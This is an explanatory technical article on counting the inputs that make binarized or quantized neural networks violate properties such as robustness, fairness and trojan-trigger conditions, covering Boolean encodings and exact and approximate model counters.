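# Counting the inputs on which a binarized or quantized neural network violates a property

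## What is counted, and why low-precision networks allow it

Quantitative verification of a neural network counts the inputs, out of a stated set, that make the network break a stated rule. It grew out of formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves a program correct on every allowed input, not just the ones someone tested. Ordinary verification of a neural network determines only whether any input breaks the rule. For most neural networks, the number of such inputs is awkward to define because the inputs range over a continuum. For networks that compute with a small, fixed set of values, it is a whole number, and since 2019 researchers have built tools that compute it exactly or estimate it within a known margin.

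### How a low-precision network computes

A neural network passes its input, a list of numbers, through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs a simple function of the sum. Training sets the weights. In a conventional network, all these numbers are 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point.

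A binarized neural network (BNN) is much sparser. Every weight is +1 or −1, and every neuron outputs a single bit. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) write the whole neuron as one equivalence:

y ↔ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b ≥ 0

The inputs x₁ to xₙ are bits, the weights are +1 or −1, and the bias b is an integer. The output y is 1 exactly when the weighted sum of the inputs plus b is at least zero. For example, a neuron with weights +1, −1, +1 and bias −1 outputs 1 on the input 101, because the sum is 1 − 0 + 1 − 1 = 1. It outputs 0 on 110, because the sum is 1 − 1 + 0 − 1 = −1.

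Real BNNs are a little more complicated. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as a weighted sum, then a batch normalization step that rescales the sum with constants from training, then the threshold. The rescaling moves the threshold and can reverse its direction, but each sum still produces one bit. The last layer instead computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score, or the first of them if there is a tie. An exact count depends on this tie rule.

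BNNs are the one-bit case of a wider family. A quantized network stores and computes its weights and activations (the values that neurons pass on) as low-precision integers or fixed-point numbers, often 4 or 8 bits wide. A fixed-point number is an integer with an agreed position for the binary point. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, define the numbers available with b bits, f of them after the point, as

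n / 2^f, for every integer n with −2^(b−1) ≤ n < 2^(b−1)

A signed fixed-point number with b = 8 bits, f = 4 of them fractional, can take 256 values, from −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 1/16. For example, the bit pattern 0010.1100 represents 2.75, or 44/16.

Arithmetic on this grid needs two further rules. A rounding mode determines which grid point replaces a result that lies between two of them. For example, the product of 0.75 and 0.8125 is 0.609375, which becomes 0.625 when rounded to the nearest grid point. An overflow mode determines how to handle results that are too large. Downing, Eiers and colleagues have a tool, VerQ2, that counts violations in networks of this kind. In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, they replace results that are too large with the largest representable value. A hidden neuron in their networks therefore outputs 0 when its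 sum is negative, the largest representable value when the sum exceeds the range, and otherwise the rounded sum.

The same weights can give different outputs under different rounding conventions. Downing and colleagues round once, after the neuron has added everything up, whereas the definition of Alsmann and colleagues rounds after every operation. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (2022) treats quantization as an interpretation of a network, in which the same parameters are evaluated in k-bit fixed-point arithmetic instead of over the real numbers. Analyzing the real-valued network is no substitute for analyzing the quantized one, because Giacobbe et al. found that attacks, and robustness to attacks, do not always carry over between the two. An exact count therefore applies to a network only under the arithmetic used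 to evaluate it.

### From "is there one?" to "how many?"

A property is a logical condition on a network's inputs and outputs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the usual form, in which every input in one set must produce an output in another. The first set is called the input region, and might contain all images that differ from one test image in at most two pixels. Verifiers mostly search this region for a counterexample, the formulation given in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). If the problem is satisfiable (SAT), the verifier returns a counterexample. If it is unsatisfiable (UNSAT), the property holds throughout the region.

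Let V be the set of inputs in the region R that violate the property. The violation count is the size of V, and the violation rate is that count divided by the size of R. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) define the rate the same way in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*. Qualitative verification checks only whether V is empty. The count also gives this result, since a count of zero is equivalent to UNSAT.

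Counting violations is useful because the yes/no answer is so often the same. Zhang and colleagues remark that an adversarial input, a slightly altered one that the network misclassifies, almost surely exists in the region. The survey *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) adds that a few counterexamples seem acceptable in a neural network, unlike in conventional software. That is plausible for a network that reads digits and much less so for one used in an aircraft, but in either case a count shows how common violations are, which the answer "SAT" does not.

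Downing and colleagues trained two networks to detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice. They then took one patient and let two of the measurements vary over 33 values each, which gives a region of 33 × 33 = 1,089 inputs. Network A misclassifies 12 of them and network B misclassifies 273. A yes/no verifier would report only that neither network is robust.

Their comparison also shows how much the result depends on the region. Over 11 regions, network A classifies an average of 90.4% of the inputs correctly and network B 95.4%, so the ranking reverses. The lowest share in any region is 42.7% for A and 74.9% for B. A violation rate describes only one region, so a claim about a whole network needs many regions or a very large one.

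### Why the count is a whole number

A region of a quantized network's input space contains finitely many inputs, and the network gives each of them one definite output. Each input either violates the property or does not, so the number of violations is an integer and has no measurement error.

Violations cannot be counted this way over real-valued inputs, because there are usually infinitely many others between any two violating points. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore defines the number of violations as the portion of the input space they fill. Marzari and colleagues instead lay a grid over the space. In their worked example, a small network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and a grid with steps of 0.01 gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 points, of which 8,951 violate the property, a rate of 87.7%. Halving the step would roughly quadruple the count but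 hardly change the rate, so the count depends on the analyst's choice of grid. They point out that a computer's number format supplies a finest possible grid, so in principle even a floating-point network has an exact count. A quantized network's grid is coarse enough to be workable, and it is the grid the network actually runs on.

The count also depends on how the inputs are encoded. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, trained BNNs on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 grey-scale images of handwritten digits. They first shrank the images to 10 × 10 and turned every pixel black or white, so their counts are over 100-bit inputs and do not transfer to the original images. Their second dataset, census records that the network uses to predict income, takes 66 bits per person. Race has five categories and occupies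 three bits, which leaves three of the eight codes without a meaning. To keep impossible people out of the count, they exclude these codes with an extra constraint. Their project page, *NPAQ*, gives it as an inequality requiring the three bits, read as a binary number, to be at most 4.

Zhang and colleagues use two kinds of region. The first contains all inputs within a given number of bit flips of a chosen input, and the second contains all inputs that agree with it outside a chosen set of positions. Both grow quickly as more bits are allowed to change. For 100-bit inputs, the region of at most two flips holds 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 inputs, and the region of at most five flips holds about 79 million. Leaving 96 positions free gives 2^96 inputs, too many to list.

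Dividing by the size of the region treats all its inputs as equally likely. Baluta and colleagues state this assumption, describing the rate as the probability of a violation for an input drawn uniformly at random. They mention weighted counting, in which the user assigns probabilities to inputs, as future work. Real images and census records are not uniformly distributed, which limits what a rate can establish about safety.

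### The properties that researchers count

Baluta and colleagues wrote the formulas that most later work uses to describe the inputs to count. In them, f(x) is the label that network f gives to input x, and ∧ means "and".

**A changed label within k bit flips.** For a chosen input u,

distance(x, u) ≤ k ∧ f(x) ≠ f(u)

The distance is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which x and u differ. An input x violates local robustness if it is at most k flips away from u and the network labels it differently from u. Zhang and colleagues compare f(x) with the true class of u instead of with f(u), which makes no difference as long as the network classifies u correctly. They also count separately for each wrong class, since mistaking a dog for a cat may be tolerable even when mistaking a tree for a car is not.

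**A trigger pattern that forces a target label.** In a trojan attack, somebody trains or alters a network so that a small pattern stamped on the input produces a label of the attacker's choice. For a pattern t that occupies the positions M,

xⱼ = tⱼ for every j in M ∧ f(x) = target

The formula holds when x carries the trigger and the network gives it the target label. The region is the set of all inputs that carry the trigger. The formula has no term for the correct label, so the count also includes inputs that a clean network would have given the target label. The count is therefore most informative when compared with the same count for the clean network.

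**A changed prediction when only a sensitive attribute changes.** This property concerns pairs of inputs:

x and x′ agree on every attribute except s ∧ xₛ = a ∧ x′ₛ = a′ ∧ f(x) ≠ f(x′)

The count covers pairs of records that differ only in a protected attribute and that the network treats differently. For example, gender might be "female" in one record and "male" in the other. Baluta and colleagues count the pairs whose prediction rises from low to high separately from those where it falls. They also give a version that counts the pairs with *unchanged* predictions, for which a high number is good. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which version was used.

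**Disagreement between two networks.** Baluta and colleagues use this one to introduce their definitions. For networks f and g with the same inputs,

f(x) ≠ g(x)

The count measures how far an altered, retrained or compressed network departs from the original. The qualitative counterpart is to require that the two never disagree. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025) pursue a guarantee of this kind in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, where a quantized network must classify inputs consistently with its floating-point original.

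### An example small enough to count by hand

Baluta and colleagues illustrate the trojan property with a BNN f that has three input bits and one output bit, and a version f₂ in which an attacker has changed some weights. The truth tables of f and f₂ are enough for counting, and the next section covers the constraints inside the two networks.

| x₁x₂x₃ | f | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 |
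| 010 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |

The trigger is x₃ = 1 and the attacker's target is the output 0. The four inputs that carry the trigger are 001, 011, 101 and 111. The original network f outputs 0 on one of them, 001, for a rate of 1/4. The altered network f₂ outputs 0 on 001 and 011, for a rate of 2/4, so the attack gains one input. Baluta and colleagues also show a second altered network whose truth table is identical to that of f, so an attacker can change weights without gaining any inputs.

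The same table gives the other counts. The networks f and f₂ disagree on one of the eight inputs, 011. If x₃ is the sensitive attribute, the inputs form four pairs that differ only in x₃ (000 with 001, 010 with 011, and so on). Flipping x₃ changes the output of f in three of these pairs and the output of f₂ in two.

As an example for robustness, f labels the input 110 as 0. Four inputs lie within one flip of 110, counting 110 itself, and f labels one of them, 111, as 1. Within two flips, f labels three of seven inputs as 1, and within three flips, which covers the whole input space, three of eight. The rate therefore drops from 3/7 to 3/8 in the larger region. Zhang and colleagues warn that the count cannot fall as the region grows, but the rate can. A low rate over a wide region can therefore hide a high rate close to the input of interest.

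### Model counting and the (ε, δ) guarantee

With 100 input bits nobody can write out the truth table, so the tools describe the violations by a Boolean formula and count its solutions. A Boolean formula combines true/false variables with "and", "or" and "not". An assignment of values that makes the formula true is a model of it, and model counting, or #SAT, is the problem of computing how many models a formula has. The network f above outputs 1 exactly when x₃ is true and at least one of x₁ and x₂ is true:

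x₃ ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₂)

where ∨ means "or". This formula has three models, the three rows of the table in which f outputs 1. The satisfiability problem, SAT, asks merely whether a formula has any model at all, and it stands to #SAT as the yes/no question about violations stands to the violation count.

Exact model counting is hard in general, and many tools settle for an estimate with an (ε, δ) guarantee. If N is the true count and r the estimate, the guarantee is that

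N / (1 + ε) ≤ r ≤ (1 + ε) · N

with probability at least 1 − δ. The tolerance ε sets how far off the estimate may be, and δ bounds the chance that it is further off than that. Baluta and colleagues use ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2 by default. For a true count of 1,000, the estimate then lies between 556 and 1,800 with a probability of at least 80%. The probability refers to the random choices that the counting algorithm makes, and has nothing to do with how likely any input is. The error is also relative to the count itself and not to the size of the region, so the guarantee is as tight, in proportion, for ten violations among 2^96 inputs as for ten billion. And when N is zero both bounds are zero, so an estimate that keeps to the guarantee never reports violations where there are none.

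## Translating a binarized network into a formula without changing the count

A model counter takes a Boolean formula as input, usually in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which is a series of clauses joined by "and". Each clause is a series of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable x or its negation ¬x. A trained network is a file of weights and floating-point constants, so it must first be translated into a formula. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018) gave what they believe is the first exact translation of a deep network into Boolean logic. They designed it to get yes/no answers from a SAT solver. Baluta and colleagues adapted it for counting, which has the stricter requirement that each violating input contribute exactly one to the total.

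### From a neuron to "at least k of n"

Batch normalization takes a BNN neuron's weighted sum, including the bias b, subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a scale α and adds a shift γ. The neuron outputs 1 if the result is at least zero:

α · (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b − μ) / σ + γ ≥ 0

The inputs x are +1 or −1 here, and everything apart from them is constant after training. If the scale is positive, the constants can all move to the right:

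w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ T, where T = μ − b − σγ/α

The next step replaces −1 and +1 by the bits 0 and 1. Let the literal ℓⱼ be xⱼ if the weight wⱼ is +1, and ¬xⱼ if it is −1. Then ℓⱼ is true exactly when the product wⱼxⱼ is +1. If L of the n literals are true, the sum is L − (n − L) = 2L − n, so the neuron outputs 1 when L ≥ (n + T)/2. Since L is a whole number, rounding the right-hand side up changes nothing:

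output = 1 ↔ at least k of ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ are true, where k = ⌈(n + T)/2⌉

A condition of the form "at least k of these literals are true" is a cardinality constraint.

Baluta and colleagues work through an example neuron v₁ with weights 1, 1, 1, bias −2, scale 0.8, standard deviation 1, shift 2 and mean −0.37. The threshold is T = −0.37 + 2 − 2/0.8 = −0.87. Three inputs of ±1 can only add up to −3, −1, 1 or 3, so the sum reaches −0.87 when at least two of the three bits are true. The formula gives the same minimum, k = ⌈(3 − 0.87)/2⌉ = ⌈1.065⌉ = 2.

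Dividing by a negative scale reverses the inequality. The neuron then outputs 1 when L ≤ (n + T)/2, or equivalently when at least ⌈(n − T)/2⌉ of the negated literals are true. If the scale is zero, the output is always 1 when the shift is at least zero and always 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues write out all these cases. Narodytska and colleagues round the threshold down for a negative scale, but refer back to their constraints for a positive scale without reversing the inequality. A literal implementation of their text gives the wrong output whenever the sum differs from the rounded threshold.

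In the 0/1 convention of Yang and colleagues, a neuron with N negative weights becomes "at least N − b of the literals are true". This convention is interchangeable with the −1/+1 convention, but each needs its own constants. For example, if the bits of v₁ were 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1, the condition x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ −0.87 would hold on every input.

### The three-input network in full

The network f whose truth table served for counting by hand has five hidden neurons, v₁ to v₅, and an output neuron y.

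| Neuron | Outputs 1 if and only if | Outputs 0 on |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2 | 000, 001, 010, 100 |
| v₂ | x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1 | 010 |
| v₃ | ¬x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1 | 100 |
| v₄ | x₁ + x₂ + ¬x₃ ≥ 1 | 001 |
| v₅ | ¬x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1 | 110 |
| y | v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅ ≥ 5 | all of the above |

The output is therefore 1 on 011, 101 and 111, as in the truth table. Baluta and colleagues print two versions of v₅. The one beside their first truth table, ¬x₁ + x₂ + ¬x₃ ≥ 1, does not reproduce that table because it rejects 101 instead of 110. The version above, which they print beside their second table, reproduces it correctly. Neurons v₂, v₃ and v₄ reject only inputs that v₁ also rejects, so one of the attacks in their example, which fixes those three neurons at 1, leaves the function unchanged.

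Joining the six rules with "and" gives a formula over nine variables. It has eight models, one for each input, because the inputs determine y and every v. Adding the trojan condition x₃ ∧ ¬y leaves one model, with the input 001. The Hamming-distance region is a cardinality constraint. For example, an input lies within one flip of 110 if at least two of x₁, x₂ and ¬x₃ are true. Adding that constraint and y to the six rules again leaves one model, with the input 111.

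### The output layer

Narodytska and colleagues encode argmax, the last layer's choice of the highest-scoring class, by comparing the classes in pairs. The variable dᵢⱼ is true when class i scores at least as high as class j, and class i is chosen if dᵢⱼ is true for every other class j.

Each comparison is another cardinality constraint. Where the two classes have the same weight, the input cancels out. Suppose the weights differ at m positions, and let L be the number of these positions at which the input favours class i. The weighted sums then differ by 2(2L − m), so class i scores at least as high as class j when

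L ≥ (2m + bⱼ − bᵢ)/4

again rounded up. In an example from Narodytska and colleagues, class 1 has weights +1, −1 and bias −0.5, and class 2 has weights −1, +1 and bias 0.2. The bound is (4 + 0.7)/4 = 1.175, which rounds up to 2. Class 1 therefore wins only if x₁ is true and x₂ is false.

Tied scores can make the count wrong. If both biases in this example were zero, the scores would tie on 00 and 11, two of the four inputs. Under the tie rule of Zhang and colleagues, a later class has to score strictly higher than an earlier one, so they add 1 to the later class's bound whenever that bound is an integer. The network then assigns three inputs to class 1 and one to class 2. Narodytska and colleagues assume for simplicity that ties do not occur. Their formula would require a tied input to have labels 1 and 2 at once, so it has no satisfying assignment for that input, and a counter would miss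 both 00 and 11.

With s classes there are s(s − 1) comparisons, or 90 for the ten digits. Checking robustness requires nine of them, because it depends only on whether the correct class beats each of the others.

### From thresholds to clauses

The remaining step turns each cardinality constraint into clauses. At least k of n literals are true if every group of n − k + 1 literals contains a true one, so one could write a clause for each group. "At least 2 of 3" becomes

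(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃)

For "at least 50 of 100", however, this takes about 10²⁹ clauses. Practical translations avoid the explosion by adding helper variables for intermediate results.

Narodytska and colleagues use a sequential counter, which goes through the literals one by one and keeps a running total. The helper variable r(i, j) is true when at least j of the first i literals are true:

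r(i, j) ↔ (ℓᵢ ∧ r(i−1, j−1)) ∨ r(i−1, j)

The first i literals include j true ones if the first i − 1 already do, or if those include j − 1 and the i-th is also true. The last helper, r(n, k), is the neuron's output. Each rule takes at most four clauses, so "at least 50 of 100" needs about 5,000 helper variables and 20,000 clauses. Of 200 robustness questions about MNIST digits, in which each pixel could change by one grey level, a SAT solver decided 180 using these clauses. Integer linear programming, applied directly to the thresholds, decided 130.

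Baluta and colleagues chose a more compact construction, the cardinality network. This sorting circuit moves the 1s to the front, so its k-th output is 1 exactly when at least k inputs are 1. For example, sorting 0, 1, 1 gives 1, 1, 0, and the 1 in second place shows that at least two inputs are 1. The circuit uses merge sort and is built from comparators, each of which sorts two bits. For inputs a and b, the comparator's first output p is "a or b" and its second output q is "a and b". Only the first k outputs of the whole circuit matter, so the construction leaves out the rest.

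For a yes/no question, a comparator needs only three clauses:

(¬p ∨ a ∨ b) ∧ (¬q ∨ a) ∧ (¬q ∨ b)

These clauses prevent an output from being 1 unless the inputs support it, but they do not force it to be 1 when the inputs do. A SAT solver still gives the correct answer, since it can always set the output to the correct value.

The translation can make a counter's result too high. Baluta and colleagues show this with the constraint x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2, which is neuron v₁ after an attacker has removed x₂ from it. Its translation is one comparator plus the requirement that q is 1. Both x₁ and x₃ then have to be 1, but p can be 0 or 1, so the translation has two models although the constraint has only one solution.

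The number of surplus models depends on the input, so dividing the total by a constant does not correct the error. Without the requirement on q, the three clauses have nine models for the four inputs: one for 00, two each for 01 and 10, and four for 11.

### Equi-witnessability and projection

Baluta and colleagues call a translation that can be counted safely *equi-witnessable*. Let φ be the original formula and ψ its translation, which contains all the variables of φ and some helpers. The two are equi-witnessable if

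(a) every model of φ can be extended to a model of ψ by some choice of values for the helpers, and

(b) every model of ψ becomes a model of φ when the helpers are deleted.

SAT solving usually requires only the much weaker condition of equisatisfiability, which means that ψ has a model if and only if φ has one.

Equi-witnessability preserves the count if the helpers are ignored. Deleting the helpers from every model of ψ and removing duplicates leaves exactly the models of φ, because (a) ensures that every model of φ is included and (b) ensures that nothing else is. Counting what remains is called projected model counting, which counts the distinct values that a chosen set of variables takes across the models and ignores all other variables. In the comparator example, the two models differ only in p, so projecting onto x₁ and x₃ gives the correct count of 1.

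A network is a conjunction of many constraints, so conjunction must also preserve equi-witnessability. Suppose φ₁ and φ₂ have equi-witnessable translations ψ₁ and ψ₂ that share no helpers. For (a), take a model of φ₁ ∧ φ₂. Some assignment to ψ₁'s helpers satisfies ψ₁, and some assignment to ψ₂'s helpers satisfies ψ₂. Since no helper is shared, the two assignments can be combined to satisfy ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂. For (b), a model of ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ satisfies both translations, so deleting the helpers leaves a model of both φ₁ and φ₂.

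The condition on helpers is needed because combining two translations that share a helper can change the count. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are unconstrained, which gives four models. If one translation adds h ↔ x₁ and the other adds h ↔ x₂ with the same h, their conjunction forces x₁ = x₂, and only two models remain after projection onto x₁ and x₂.

Translating the network one neuron at a time, with fresh helpers for each, is therefore enough. The hidden neurons' output bits, such as v₁, must be shared because they are the next layer's inputs, so they count as original variables in this argument. They add no surplus models because the network's inputs determine them. Baluta and colleagues call the inputs an *independent support* of the network formula, meaning a set of variables whose values fix all the others. The sequential counter's rules hold in both directions, so the inputs also fix every helper.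 Apart from ties, the older translation therefore preserves the count even without projection.

Projection does not correct every error in a translation. Suppose a translation ensures that v₁ is 1 only when at least two bits are true, but not the converse. Then v₁ can be 0 on the input 111, so the formula allows the output y to be either 0 or 1 for that input, which breaks condition (b). To prevent this, the translation must also require that at least n − k + 1 of a neuron's literals are false when the neuron outputs 0.

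Negating a finished translation also gives the wrong count. The constraint x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2 is false on three of four inputs, but the negation of its translation has a model for all four, including 11, because a wrong value for q makes the translation false. Counting the inputs that satisfy a property instead of those that violate it requires negating the property before translating it, or subtracting the violation count from the size of the region.

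Baluta and colleagues mark the variables to project onto in the CNF file, and their counter, ApproxMC3, reads the marks. Their tool can also write the file without counting, as the *NPAQ* page documents. A counter that ignores the marks can then give a count that is too high.

### How large the formulas become

The choice of translation determines the size of the formula and whether the inputs fix the helpers.

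| Translation of "at least k of n" | Order of size | Helper variables |
|---|---|---|
| One clause per group | number of groups of n − k + 1 literals | none |
| Sequential counter | n · k | fixed by the inputs |
| Cardinality network | n · log²k | can be free, so projection is needed |
| Binary adders | n | equi-witnessability suspected, not proved |
| Binary decision diagram | n² | equi-witnessability suspected, not proved |

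The suspicions in the last two rows are those of Baluta and colleagues, who proved the property only for cardinality networks.

For a network with l layers of m neurons, each with n inputs, and s output classes, they give a total on the order of m·n·l + s²·n variables and clauses. This is linear in the number of weights, but it treats k as a constant. In a wide layer k usually grows with n, which adds the factor log²k. Their largest formulas had about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses, for networks with at most 51,410 parameters. Writing a formula took no more than a minute. The bottleneck may instead be the formula's size, as Yang and colleagues argue, because a few hundred neurons can produce millions of clauses for the solver or counter to process.

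Pseudo-Boolean constraints are a more compact alternative. They are linear inequalities with integer coefficients over variables that are 0 or 1. Neuron v₁ needs two of them:

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2·¬v₁ ≥ 2

¬x₁ + ¬x₂ + ¬x₃ + 2·v₁ ≥ 2

If v₁ is 1, the second inequality holds automatically and the first requires two true bits. If v₁ is 0, the first holds automatically and the second requires two false bits. This form adds no helper variables, so the count needs no projection. Yang and colleagues compared the two forms on 125 robustness questions with no violation. Within 500 seconds per question, the pseudo-Boolean solver RoundingSat solved 123 and the CNF solver CaDiCaL solved 77. The comparison tested only whether a violation exists. Counting violations requires a counter that accepts such inequalities. Some newer solvers and counters take the neuron's rule itself as input.

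### When the deployed arithmetic differs

Rounding the threshold is exact over the real numbers, as shown above, although Baluta and colleagues call it a "sound approximation". However, the deployed network may evaluate batch normalization in floating-point arithmetic, and an error there can change a neuron's output if the threshold is very close to a value that the sum can take.

Suppose v₁ had a mean of −0.5 instead of −0.37. In exact arithmetic, T is then −1, which is the sum for an input with one true bit, so k is 1. But a computer cannot store 0.8 exactly in binary. As a 32-bit number it is about 0.800000012, so for a sum of −1 the neuron computes −2.5 × 0.800000012 + 2. The exact result is slightly below zero, which gives an output of 0 and k = 2. A processor that first rounds the product to 32 bits gets −2, adds 2 and outputs 1. A processor with a fused multiply-add instruction rounds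 only once, at the end, and outputs 0. The neuron therefore outputs 1 on either seven or four of the eight inputs, depending on the hardware and the compiler.

Such near misses should be rare with trained constants, but one in an early layer can affect a large share of the inputs. Yang and colleagues note that their formulation avoids these problems because it uses integer biases and has no floating-point arithmetic. This protects the count only if the deployed network also compares integers. Otherwise, one can find k by running the deployed normalization on every possible sum, since a neuron with n inputs has only n + 1 of them. Networks with several bits per value have their own rounding rules.

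## Exact counting by search, and why the problem is hard

Most exact #SAT counters are modified SAT solvers. A SAT solver can stop at the first model it finds, but a counter has to account for all of them, and a formula can have too many to visit one by one (2^90, for example). Exact counters avoid visiting each model by splitting the formula into independent parts and storing the count of every part they finish.

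### How the search works

Take a formula with five variables:

(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c ∨ d) ∧ (d ∨ e)

The counter first branches. It picks a variable, say c, and counts the models with c true and the models with c false separately.

If c is true, the middle clause is satisfied and can be removed. That leaves (a ∨ b) and (d ∨ e), which share no variables, so every solution of one combines with every solution of the other. Each has three solutions, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 models with c true. The counter caches the count for each clause.

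If c is false, (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ d) ∧ (d ∨ e) remains. This does not split, so the counter branches again, on a. When a is true, only d can satisfy ¬a ∨ d, so d must be true, an inference called unit propagation. All the clauses now hold whatever b and e are, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 models. When a is false, propagation makes b true and leaves (d ∨ e), whose count of 3 is already in the cache. The two branches on a give 4 + 3 = 7 models, and the whole formula has 9 + 7 = 16 models out of 32 assignments.

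In larger formulas, many branches end in a contradiction. The counter gives each of these branches a count of 0. It also records the cause of the contradiction so that it can skip other branches that would fail in the same way (Yang, Lai and Meel, 2025, *On Top-Down Pseudo-Boolean Model Counting*).

In *GANAK*, Sharma, Roy and colleagues trace the splitting to the counter Relsat (2000) and the combination of caching with clause learning to Cachet (2004).

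### From the search to a reusable circuit

A record of the search is a new way to write the formula. Each branch becomes an "or" and each split becomes an "and":

(c ∧ (a ∨ b) ∧ (d ∨ e)) ∨ (¬c ∧ ((a ∧ d) ∨ (¬a ∧ b ∧ (d ∨ e))))

The search also branched inside the small clauses, so (d ∨ e) stands for d ∨ (¬d ∧ e), and likewise for (a ∨ b). A circuit drawn from the record needs only one copy of (d ∨ e), with two connections to it, because the search retrieved the second occurrence from the cache.

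Such a circuit is in deterministic decomposable negation normal form (d-DNNF). "Negation normal form" means that "not" applies only to single variables. "Decomposable" means that the inputs of an "and" share no variables, so their counts multiply. "Deterministic" means that the inputs of an "or" are never true together, so their counts add. A single pass from the variables upward therefore computes the total, multiplying by 2 for each variable that a branch leaves free. *Model Counting in the Wild* (2024) credits Darwiche with introducing this form for counting in 2004, in a program called c2d.

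We can use the circuit to answer further questions without another search. Replacing the literal e by 0 and repeating the pass gives 6, the number of models in which e is false. For a network, the same pass could count the violating images in which a particular pixel is black.

It also handles weighted counting. As *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* defines it, each variable x has a weight w between 0 and 1, and ¬x has the weight 1 − w. The weight of a model is the product of the weights of its literals, and the weighted count is the sum over all models. If c is true with probability 0.9 and every other variable with probability 0.5, the example gives

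0.9 × 9/16 + 0.1 × 7/16 = 0.55

compared with 0.5 when all assignments are equally likely. Weights of this kind treat the variables as independent, which neighbouring pixels are not. Correlations require extra variables and clauses, and researchers have used these to express Bayesian networks, which are models of dependent random variables, as weighted counting problems.

*CCDD* (2022) points out that four leading counters, c2d, D4, Ganak and SharpSAT-TD, all search for circuits of one restricted kind, Decision-DNNF, in which every "or" is a branch on a variable. Beyersdorff, Hoffmann and Kasche (2026) show in *Proof Systems That Tightly Characterise Model Counting Algorithms* that proof systems built on these circuits closely match what current counters do. If a formula has no small circuit of this kind, switching between these counters is unlikely to help much.

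### Ganak: exact with a stated probability

The cache can use up a computer's memory, so it matters how a counter labels the parts it stores. Cachet stored the clauses themselves, while its successor sharpSAT stores only the index numbers of the variables and clauses. If a to e are variables 1 to 5 and (d ∨ e) is clause 3, sharpSAT stores that part as 4, 5, 3.

Ganak shortens the label further, to a 64-bit hash of this code. Two different parts can then have the same hash by chance, in which case Ganak retrieves the wrong count. Sharma and colleagues bound the probability of this ever happening in a run. For t stored parts and a hash of m bits, it is at most

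t² · 2.004^(m/64) / 2^m

Ganak keeps the probability that a hash collision makes the count wrong below a chosen δ, 0.05 by default. A 64-bit hash allows about 680 million parts within that limit. If the search produces more, Ganak starts again with a hash twice as long.

The count is exact with probability at least 1 − δ. This is stronger than the (ε, δ) guarantee, which allows some error even when it holds. But if a collision occurs, the error has no guaranteed bound. Sharma and colleagues found no wrong counts in their experiments.

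Ganak can also do projected counting, which formulas with free helper variables require. It branches only on the variables being projected onto, here the network's inputs. Once these are all set, it checks whether any assignment of the helper variables satisfies the remaining clauses, and counts 1 if so and 0 if not. The extra models that a cardinality network introduces therefore don't inflate the count.

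Soos and Meel (2025) present a new version, Ganak2, in *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter*. It uses more techniques from SAT solving to simplify the remaining formula, and it separates the variables it branches on from those it can leave to a SAT solver. It also adapts chronological backtracking, in which the search goes back one step at a time after a contradiction, so that it keeps finished work that a longer jump would discard. Within an hour per formula, Ganak2 counted the solutions of 1,121 of 1,600 competition formulas, compared with 1,032 for the best earlier method.

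*Efficient Incremental #SAT via Cross-Instance Knowledge Reuse* (2026) keeps the cache from one formula to the next. Clause 3 of one formula may be unrelated to clause 3 of another, so the method goes back to storing clauses in full rather than by index number. This could suit robustness checks, where an analyst counts the same network's violations around many different images, but only if the network's formula breaks into parts worth storing.

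### Counting with the thresholds intact

All of these programs need CNF. A pseudo-Boolean counter instead takes linear inequalities over bits, so a neuron stays as two constraints. *Engineering an Exact Pseudo-Boolean Model Counter* (Yang and Meel, 2023) introduced the first exact one, PBCount. It works from the bottom up, turning each constraint into an algebraic decision diagram, which is like a binary decision diagram but with numbers at its endpoints, and multiplying the diagrams together. It removes each variable by summing over its two values, as early as it can, to keep the diagrams small. *Towards Projected and Incremental Pseudo-Boolean Model Counting* (Yang and Meel, 2024) presents its successor, PBCount2, which adds projected counting and a cache for series of related problems.

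Yang, Lai and Meel's counter, PBMC, applies the branching search to such constraints. It labels each cached part with the unset variables, the constraints not yet satisfied and the *gap* of each constraint, which is how much its left-hand side must still increase to satisfy it. If a neuron requires at least 50 of 100 literals to be true and four of the first ten are true, the gap is 46, whichever four they are. Those ten literals have 1,024 possible settings but only 11 possible gaps, so for a single neuron the cache saves nearly all the work.

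### Why dense layers resist splitting

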